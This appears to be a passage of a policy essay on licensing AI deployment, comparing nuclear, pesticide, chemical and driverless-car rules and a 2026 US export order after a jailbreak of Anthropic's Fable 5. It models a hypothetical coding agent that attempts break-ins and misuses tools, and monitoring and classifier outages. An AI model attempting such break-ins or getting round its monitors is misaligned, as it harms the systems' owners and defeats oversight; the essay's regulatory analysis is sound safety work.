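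The classifier is much easier to test because the developer can stage as many attempts as it likes. If a looser threshold lowers the catch rate from 99 to 98 percent, the number of attempts that get through doubles, from 0.37 to 0.73 a year. The developer could detect that change with a thousand staged attempts as reliably as it could detect a doubling in the model's attempts with ten million runs. Detecting a 10 percent rise in missed attempts would take about 64,000 staged attempts, if they were varied enough to count as independent.

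The developer can test a larger computing budget in advance by running the system at the highest budget it expects to sell, though such tests measure only ability. Earlier tests provide no baseline for a new tool. For example, tests run before an agent had access to a cloud account could not include harm done through that account.

The effect of a tenfold increase in use is the simplest to calculate, but such an increase is also the change these rules are least likely to cover. It clearly breaks the safety case's claim, yet the developer has changed neither the system nor its purpose. Even if the AI Act classed the agent as high-risk, the increase would therefore probably not be a substantial modification. The FDA's plans also cover changes to a device, not the number of patients who use it. A licence therefore needs a separate cap on use, whatever its rule for updates.

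The changes can also affect one another. A new model and a larger token budget may each be safe when introduced alone but unsafe together, so the developer should test the combination it plans to release.

Nuclear operators can estimate such combined effects with risk models that they and the NRC have refined over decades. No AI regulator has accepted a comparable model, so a developer that cannot measure an increase in risk should have to seek approval. While the developer waits for a decision, the licence could allow a short trial on perhaps 1 percent of runs. This would limit the harm from a bad update and reveal common faults, but a trial of 1,000 runs a day would produce an attempted break-in only about once in three years.

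## Who must obey the conditions, and what follows a breach?

The coding agent's developer would hold the illustrative licence, but it can't ensure alone that every condition is met. It can enforce the limit of 100,000 runs a day, but it can't stop a customer's employee from sharing a password, and it may not know that a customer has connected the agent to a new tool. Several parties may stand between the developer and the end user who types a request. A cloud host may run the model on its servers and sell access to it. A deployer uses the agent in its business, and the end user is usually one of the deployer's staff.

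| Assumption | Who can keep it true | How others can help |
|---|---|---|
| Level of use | Whoever runs the model, either the developer or the cloud host | A deployer can limit its own share |
| Users | The deployer, which knows its staff | The developer can check who the deployer is and close accounts |
| Tools | The developer for its own tools, the deployer for any it adds | The cloud host can block network traffic |
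| Configuration | The developer for the model and classifier, the deployer for its own instructions and settings | The cloud host can prove what its servers have loaded |
| Monitoring and response | The developer, which receives the alerts | The deployer can tell whether it authorised an action, and may be able to undo it |

The daily cap on runs is as hard to divide among customers as among clouds. If the developer has 400 customers, quotas of 250 runs each would add up to a cap of 100,000, but light users would leave most of their quotas unused. It is simpler to let the party that counts the total refuse further runs once the cap is reached.

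The developer could pass on the other conditions through its terms of service, but the regulator would then have no direct power over a deployer that broke them. Pesticide law and chemicals law offer two ways to bind users directly.

### Pesticide labels and exposure scenarios

EPA normally has to register a pesticide and approve its label before a company can sell it in the United States. The label gives the permitted crops, the maximum dose, the protective clothing and often how long workers must stay out of a treated field. Federal law prohibits anyone from using a registered pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling". A farmer who exceeds the dose breaks the law, even if he has no contract with the manufacturer and has never dealt with EPA. Only certified applicators, or people they supervise, may use the more dangerous products.

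The law allows a few departures from the label. Unless the label forbids it, a farmer may generally use a lower dose or treat a listed crop for a pest that the label doesn't mention.

A similar label for the coding agent might prohibit deployers from connecting it to accounts that can move money. Every deployer would have to obey it, whichever company sold them access. But a pesticide label limits the dose on each field, not the number of fields. An AI label could likewise limit the tools and tokens in each run but not the number of runs, so the regulator would still need a central cap on runs.

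The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, gives users more freedom. A company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year generally has to assess its safety. If the substance is hazardous, the assessment includes exposure scenarios, which set out the operating conditions and protective measures that make each use safe. These scenarios resemble the assumptions in a safety case. The supplier attaches them to the safety data sheet it sends to business customers. A customer whose use falls outside the scenarios has several options.

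- It can change its process to match the scenario.
- It can ask the supplier to assess the new use. The supplier may refuse on safety grounds.
- It can write its own chemical safety report and notify the European Chemicals Agency. Some customers, including those that use less than a tonne a year, don't have to write the report, though they must still control the risks.

Sometimes a customer can show by arithmetic that its conditions are just as safe. Suppose a scenario assumes that workers breathe a vapour at 10 units for four hours a day. A factory that works for eight hours but halves the concentration with ventilation exposes its workers to the same daily dose. The supplier has to indicate which conditions a customer may trade off in this way.

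REACH also requires customers to tell their supplier if they learn something that casts doubt on its protective measures. An AI licence should impose an equivalent duty, because deployers will often see a failure before the developer does.

Under a REACH-style rule, a deployer that wanted to give the coding agent access to a cloud account could either ask the developer to extend the safety case or write a supplementary one itself. The rule would suit a product with thousands of uses, but few deployers could do the testing that a supplementary case requires. Ruling out a failure that happens once in a million runs takes about three million runs without that failure, and a small firm may not make that many in a decade. So a regulator should probably require approval for new tools and accept notification only for changes that clearly lower the risk.

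### Deployers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act combines parts of both approaches for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, a deployer must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. It must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

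This resembles the duty to follow a pesticide label, except that the EPA approves pesticide labels, whereas for most high-risk AI uses no regulator approves the instructions a provider writes before they take effect. A provider could therefore tell deployers to have a person check every output, and assume in its own assessment that they do, while knowing that few will.

Article 25 is closer to REACH. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a customer adapts the coding agent to rank job applicants. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. The original developer must provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product must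 not be turned into a high-risk system.

Neither article applies yet. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The coding agent would probably not be high-risk in its ordinary use.

### When the weights are public

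A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer keep any of the five kinds of assumption true. The law can still bind companies that host the model for others, because they have customer accounts and logs and can add a classifier. A regulator could treat a large host like a REACH customer and require it to write its own safety case.

A duty like the one to follow a pesticide's label would also apply to people who run the model on their own machines, but inspectors would rarely find them. Shops that sell the more dangerous pesticides at least have to record who bought them.

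Publishing a model also takes away the regulator's strongest remedy, because suspending the developer's licence has no effect on copies already downloaded. If EPA cancels a pesticide's registration, the manufacturer stops selling it and the existing stock eventually runs out, but downloaded copies of a model can be used indefinitely. The regulator therefore has to decide before publication, on the assumption that it won't be able to correct a mistake.

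### Limits with a required action

For a model that the developer still controls, the regulator can decide in advance what must happen when a condition fails. American nuclear licences do this through technical specifications, which set a plant's operating limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, these limits come from the plant's safety analysis report. Any temperature, pressure or operating restriction that an accident analysis assumes at the start must become a limit in the licence if the accident threatens a barrier against the release of radioactive material. The operator must also summarise the reasons for each limit, but these don't become part of the specifications.

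The rule treats the whole safety analysis report as binding for some old licences that never designated specifications. That might be a good default for AI, since it would give developers a strong reason to propose precise conditions.

The rule distinguishes two main kinds of limit. A safety limit protects a physical barrier. If the plant exceeds that limit, the operator must shut down the reactor and may not restart it without the NRC's permission. A limiting condition for operation sets the minimum equipment or performance needed to run safely. If the plant falls below it, the operator must either shut down the reactor or take the remedial action in the specifications until the plant meets the condition again. Part 53, another set of NRC reactor rules in the eCFR, gives operators the same choice.

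The deadlines are in each plant's own specifications. For example, the NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors cover the two diesel generators that supply emergency power if the grid fails.

1. If one generator fails, the operator checks the plant's connections to the grid within an hour and every eight hours after that.
2. Within about a day, the operator confirms that the other generator doesn't have the same fault.
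3. The operator has 72 hours to repair the broken one. (Some plants have longer.)
4. If both fail, the operator has two hours to get one working.
5. If the operator misses a deadline, it must stop generating power within six hours and bring the reactor to a cold shutdown within 36.

An operator that meets these deadlines has complied with its licence even though the equipment failed, so it has less reason to hide the failure. The specifications also require periodic checks, because the deadlines usually run from when the operator discovers the fault. Operators typically start each generator at least once a month. If a generator breaks just after a test, the fault could go unnoticed for a month before the 72 hours begin, so the interval between tests may matter far more than the repair time.

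The coding agent's licence could treat a monitoring outage in the same way. The deadlines below are invented.

| What has happened | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring fails | Switch off the browser and all outside connections, so that code runs in isolation | 1 minute, automatically |
| | Check that the classifier doesn't have the same fault | 30 minutes |
| | Restore monitoring | 4 hours |
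| | Review the runs made during the outage | 48 hours |
| Monitoring and the classifier both fail | Stop all runs | 1 minute, automatically |
| The developer misses a deadline | Refuse new runs and bring active ones to a safe stop | 1 hour |

Software could send a test alert every five minutes, so that an outage would not stay hidden for long. A monthly drill would show whether the staff respond.

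The regulator can use the safety case to check whether four hours is reasonable. At 100,000 runs a day, the agent makes about one attempt every ten days. In the worst case, every attempt during an outage eventually gets past the classifier because nobody stops the agent. A four-hour outage would then add about 0.017 successful attempts, less than 3 percent of the yearly margin of 0.63. Cutting the outside connections should reduce that number. But about 38 such outages in a year would use up the margin, so the licence should also limit total outage time, perhaps to 24 hours a year.

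Stopping an agent can also do harm. An agent halted while moving a customer's database may leave it unusable, so the last row allows an hour for a safe stop. The developer should test these actions as carefully as the agent's normal work. In a 2023 accident in San Francisco, for example, an automatic safety response went wrong.

### Driverless cars in California

Driverless cars are the closest existing example of licensed AI. In addition to the federal cap on exempted vehicles, California requires companies to get permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers.

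In 2022, the CPUC issued its first permit for a passenger service with no driver in the car to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The permit allowed 30 cars on selected streets in San Francisco, at up to 30 miles per hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The service had to stop in heavy rain, fog or smoke, and in hail, sleet or snow. An earlier permit from the California DMV let Cruise's competitor Waymo use roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and light fog. Engineers call these conditions the car's operational design domain.

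By August 2023 Cruise had a much larger fleet. After one of its cars collided with an emergency vehicle, the DMV asked the company to halve the number on the road. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*.

On 2 October, another driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Cruise said the car had detected a collision and was pulling over to avoid further safety problems.

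The California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit on 24 October for two reasons. The car's attempt to pull over suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. Cruise had also failed to tell officials about this second movement when it met them the day after the accident. The video it showed them ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. In a companion order, the California DMV suspended the deployment permit, citing misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied withholding any video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise’s driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023).

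The DMV therefore based the suspension on how the car behaved and what the company disclosed, not on a breach of the limits on roads, speed, weather or fleet size. A developer could similarly keep to every numerical limit in its licence and still deserve to lose it.

The accident happened under Cruise's deployment permit, but the DMV also suspended driverless testing because the test cars, though a different configuration, might share the flaw. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

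### California's current rules

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must now submit a detailed description of a safety case to get a deployment permit, which is the rules' closest link to AI licensing. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires evidence on five subjects, including "artificial intelligence safety", and lets the department consult outside experts.

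Manufacturers of ordinary cars also need at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage, first with a safety driver and then without. By the rule of three, even after 50,000 miles without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles. American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles, so most of the argument that the cars are safe has to come from the safety case.

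The manufacturer has to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the area they were designed for. This is stronger than a promise to stay inside it, and an AI developer could do something similar by building the token limit into the software. The manufacturer needs approval to add roads, areas or car models, change the hours, remove a weather restriction, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The increase counts from the speed in the approved permit, so the manufacturer can't avoid review by raising the speed in small steps. The list of changes that need approval doesn't include ordinary software updates or a larger fleet.

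The rules also cover cars that the manufacturer has sold. The manufacturer must not let a customer's car drive itself on public roads until the car has the required updates. If the DMV suspends the permit, the manufacturer must stop deploying the affected cars with self-driving enabled and notify their owners. These duties fall on the company that controls the software, so compliance doesn't depend on thousands of owners.

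California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new enforcement tools. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also close an area, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. An AI regulator could use an equivalent order to make every copy of an agent stop contacting a network under attack.

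The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a safety driver, without suspending the whole permit. In August 2023 it needed Cruise's agreement to cut the company's fleet. A full suspension normally requires 30 days' notice, but the DMV can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, undisclosed functions or misrepresented safety information. The manufacturer can then get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, though the suspension continues in the meantime.

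Each car's recorder must preserve sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but the rules set no minimum for the time afterwards, which is when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. The DMV can demand other video and records that the company has kept.

### Suspension or a smaller restriction?

The DMV soon used its power to impose a partial restriction. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another had apparently tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV told KQED that this happened after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed similar incidents in May.

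CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo still serves ordinary streets and says it provides more than half a million trips a week in total. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that some trips will take longer or cost more without freeways, but most passengers can still travel.

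A complete suspension would have left those passengers to find other transport, mostly with human drivers. Waymo claims its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. If that is true, stopping the whole service could cause more injuries than it prevents. Suspending the coding agent could also cause more harm than it prevents if customers switched to a downloaded model with no classifier. A regulator whose only sanction is suspension may also hesitate to use it once hospitals or banks depend on the system, and developers will know this.

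The same cases are the best argument against graded responses. Halving Cruise's fleet in August 2023 left the other half on the road with the same software. Waymo paused freeway trips in May 2026, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, yet its cars were entering construction zones again by November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a similar pattern with school buses, where most of the violations under investigation came after a software update meant to prevent them. A regulator should therefore lift a restriction only after someone, preferably from outside the company, has tested the correction, though California's rules let the DMV rely on data from the manufacturer.

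The choice of restriction should depend on what has gone wrong. If the coding agent attempts break-ins three times as often as its safety case assumes, the expected number of successes rises to about 1.1 a year. Halving the number of runs would cut that to 0.55 and make the claim true again. But if the agent has found a way to misuse one tool, withdrawing the tool ends that kind of damage and lets other work continue, whereas halving its use only halves the damage. The freeway ban is the same type of restriction as withdrawing a tool.

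Misrepresentation justifies a much broader suspension, because a partial restriction works only if the developer reports honestly. If the regulator no longer trusts the logs, it can't know that a tool is off or that use has halved. A developer should face little penalty for an outage it reports and repairs on time, but if it conceals one, it should expect to lose permission for everything the regulator can't check independently.

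Some customers will still need the service after a breach. The licence could require the developer to keep the last approved version ready to run, without access to tools, on servers that an outside party can inspect. It could also require hospitals and similar deployers to keep and practise a manual procedure, as they already do for power cuts.

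## Which laws and orders now tie AI deployment to what was assessed?

On 12 June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. The United States has no general licence for deploying frontier AI, so this is a rare example of a government imposing a condition on a model already in use. Laws in the European Union, California and New York rely less on permission and more on what developers write about risk, and these laws make those documents enforceable to different degrees.

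### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that block hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can immediately impose such a requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter. Lawfare explains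 that these letters avoid the delay of public consultation on a new rule. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

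The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified this. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

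Anthropic says the report behind the order described how Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its own tests, Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

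A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before release and approved its deployment, the Miami Herald reported. If so, both sides would have benefited from agreeing beforehand what kind of jailbreak would end the approval. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, and probably a universal one eventually. A safety case built on that expectation would still hold after the Amazon report if the company's tests are right, but one that assumed nobody could get past the safeguards would not.

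### A condition on nationality

The order was unenforceable in practice because Anthropic's account records did not reliably show nationality. Compliance was easy to verify only if nobody used the system at all, so a condition about some users ended up barring everyone.

Even a good identity check would not have solved the problem. Suppose a service has 60 million users who are foreign nationals, and its check wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of them. It would still admit 60,000 people whom the order excluded. A workable licence would require the company to run a specified check, keep the results and close any account that fails. An inspector could verify each of these steps, and the company would know how to comply.

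Nationality was also a poor measure of the risk. The order covered Anthropic engineers with foreign passports but allowed an American to use the model and pass its answers to anyone. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as machines with serial numbers that officials can track. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* similarly objects that the rules were built for separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas anyone can call a model through an API at any time.

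On 26 June, Lutnick replaced part of the order with a condition that Anthropic could check. He allowed organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could therefore check whether an account belonged to a listed organisation instead of finding out each user's nationality. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

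Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if its safety case depends on who its users are and Fable 5's depends on its classifiers. The government could check a list of organisations quickly, but it needed more time to test a classifier. Restricting access to listed organisations is still vulnerable to stolen logins, as any account register is.

### The undertakings that replaced the licence

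Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. His letter listed three commitments by the company, which Spencer Fane summarises:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

The Commerce Department may reimpose the licence if circumstances change or if Anthropic "fail[s] to adhere to its commitments". The commitments therefore work somewhat like licence conditions, although no licence is in force. They would be hard to enforce fairly, because the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the order and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. California's driverless car rules at least give a suspended company a hearing. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are also undisclosed.

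Of the three commitments, only the duty to report malicious activity could easily become a testable condition. The Commerce Department could define the activity, set a deadline of perhaps 24 hours and compare the reports with Anthropic's logs. Whether a company acts "proactively" is much harder to test, because a company that found nothing may have searched badly or had nothing to find.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users see a notice. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards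 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The 99 percent catch rate covers one technique and may not hold for the next, and none of the three commitments in the letter mentions the classifier or its version. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, says the company will probably satisfy the government with more safeguards and testing, but that "there is never a permanent, foolproof fix". He is equally doubtful about strict controls, because foreign customers who lose access to an American product have a reason to buy or develop another. His argument supports conditions that require repeated testing over those that record a single good result.

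Anthropic has since proposed a way to score the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. A licence could require the developer to restrict access within a fixed time when a jailbreak reaches a certain score.

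Such a scale would have helped in June. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion if other models could do the same work, and the government would have had to dispute that finding instead of relying on a general fear of misuse. But a developer gains from a low score, so someone else should assign it. The proposal also doesn't say how to combine the four scores. A regulator would need to know whether a jailbreak that gives experts a large advantage but that only a few people could discover is worse than a minor one that everyone knows.

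By September, relations had improved. Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). Outsiders have no published standard against which to check that judgement of the company's conduct.

### Whether export law reaches a model

The order's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

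Treating access to a model as an export is new. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS took the view that a foreign customer who uses software remotely, without receiving the technology or the source code, has not received an export. A bill pending in June, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review also points out that the letter controls the models themselves and does not identify which outputs or regulated items caused the concern. Lawfare, by contrast, describes the legal framework as at least plausible on its face.

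The order also had no interagency review, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that it did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping that review allowed a fast response, but a regulator that can act so quickly should have to explain its decision soon afterwards.

Even if the courts accept the government's theory, export law covers only the part of a safety case that concerns who receives a technology and where. An American customer could have run Fable 5 any number of times, with any tools, without needing an export licence.

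### The European Union's reports on assumptions

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

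The Act gives little detail on how to do this. In July 2025 the Commission therefore published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which includes a chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, while others have to show it another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

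A company that has signed must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". Those conditions are very close to a list of a safety case's assumptions.

The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives several examples:

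- One of the conditions the developer listed has come about.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, perhaps through further training, new tools or more computing for each task.
- People use the model differently, or in different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on whether the original tests still apply.

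If the developer itself plans the change, it has to finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months, even if nothing triggers an update.

Suppose the coding agent's developer has signed the Code and writes that its justification fails above 274,000 runs a day. If customers reach 300,000, the developer must revise the report, but the Code doesn't automatically require it to turn customers away. If the new assessment finds the risk unacceptable, the developer has committed to act, which could mean restricting use or withdrawing the model.

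The weakness is that the developer chooses the conditions. If its report omits the number of runs, a rise in use leads to an update only if somebody decides the change is material. The AI Office could borrow the air regulators' approach and ask, for every figure missing from a report, whether the justification would still hold at the largest value the developer's computers allow.

The Code also applies to only some internal use. Its commitments cover risks during development and after release, and a Model Report must describe how the model helps develop or test other models. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the market, and it exempts research and testing before then. A research model that a company never intends to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, would probably not be covered.

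### How a European commitment becomes binding

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission make a provider's commitments legally binding. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026.

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an API or to the source code.
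2. If it has serious concerns about a systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company.
3. During the dialogue, the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk.
4. The Commission may decide to "make those commitments binding" and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

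The coding agent's developer could offer to stay below 100,000 runs a day, keep the tested classifier on, and leave out the cloud-account tool until the Commission has seen new test results. A decision under Article 93 would then work much like licence conditions. The main difference is timing, since the Commission acts on a concern about a particular model, usually after release, whereas a licence is required before release and applies to everyone.

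Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include intentionally or negligently breaching the Act, supplying misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

That last phrase may not cover commitments a provider volunteered, since the provider could argue that the Commission never requested them as measures. The Commission could reply that breaking a commitment shows the provider is no longer adequately reducing the risk, which breaches Article 55. The safest course would be for the decision to state that each commitment also counts as a requested measure, if the courts accept that drafting.

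The EU's competition law is clearer, because it expressly allows fines for breaking a binding commitment. In 2009, Microsoft promised to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers, and the Commission made the promise binding. In 2011, Microsoft released an update to Windows 7 without the screen, which it blamed on a technical error. Some 15 million users were not shown the screen over about 14 months, and in 2013 the Commission fined the company €561 million.

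The case resembles the configuration problem in AI because an ordinary software update broke Microsoft's promise for more than a year, even though the promise was precise and anyone with a new computer could check it. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a developer's commitment about a classifier on its own servers, so the Commission should require regular tests and records from the start.

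### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish, and "comply with", a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This makes the framework legally binding, which a company's safety policy usually is not. If a developer breaks its framework, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

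SB 53 binds a developer to its stated assumptions if they appear in the framework as commitments. If the framework for the coding agent says that the company will not exceed 100,000 runs a day without a new assessment, exceeding that number without one would break the law. A forecast of 100,000 runs a day would not have the same effect. The law also protects statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

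The developer can also rewrite the commitment without anyone's approval. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could raise the limit to 500,000 on 1 March, apply it at once and explain why by the end of the month. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, because a precise number is easier to break than a promise to monitor use carefully.

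Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a report on it, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. For models used inside the company, SB 53 requires the framework to address the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months, but it can continue that use without the state accepting the assessment.

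New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so compliance would have depended on the release itself as well as on whether the developer kept to its own commitments. Governor Hochul signed the law in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's. It is still stricter than California's in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the penalty can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

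For a company earning $20 billion a year, a $3 million penalty is 0.015 percent of revenue, or 1/200 of the EU's maximum. A developer might rationally pay it to keep a popular product running, unless each day or each run counts as a separate violation.

Another Californian proposal, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the Attorney General approve independent private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would give the developer a defence if someone later sued for injury or damage. A certifier could make the certificate depend on the safety case's assumptions and withdraw it if the developer departed from them. The developer could still operate without a certificate, so the conditions would bind it only as long as it wanted legal protection. Certifiers would also compete for customers, which could encourage them to set easy conditions.

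An outside audit can strengthen any of these laws, but how much depends on what the company's framework contains. If the framework sets a limit of 100,000 runs, an auditor can compare the run log with that limit and report a breach. If it sets no limit, the auditor has nothing to compare the log with, and a clean audit shows only that the company kept the promises it chose to make.

### Voluntary arrangements and proposals in Washington

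The federal government officially prefers voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before the letter to Anthropic, says that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order provides for up to 30 days of government access to some models before release and tells agencies to develop a classified way of testing cyber capability.

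A government request can have much the same effect as a rule when a company has just seen a competitor lose two products overnight. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave officials the partners' names. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards broader release, according to Mayer Brown. Spencer Fane argues that orders backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary system coercive in practice.

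The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the heads of six technology companies on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help a company notice that its deployment no longer matches its safety case. But no court can enforce the Accord, and a company that ignores its auditor risks embarrassment and perhaps losing the administration's goodwill.

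Only Congress could create a general federal licence, so a House bill such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) or a company's draft such as Anthropic's imposes no duty unless Congress enacts it. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an obvious interest in a predictable process, but the June order supports its argument. A statute could have required the government to name the failed assumption, limit the first restriction to the configuration concerned, and give Anthropic a deadline for presenting new evidence.

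### Registration in China

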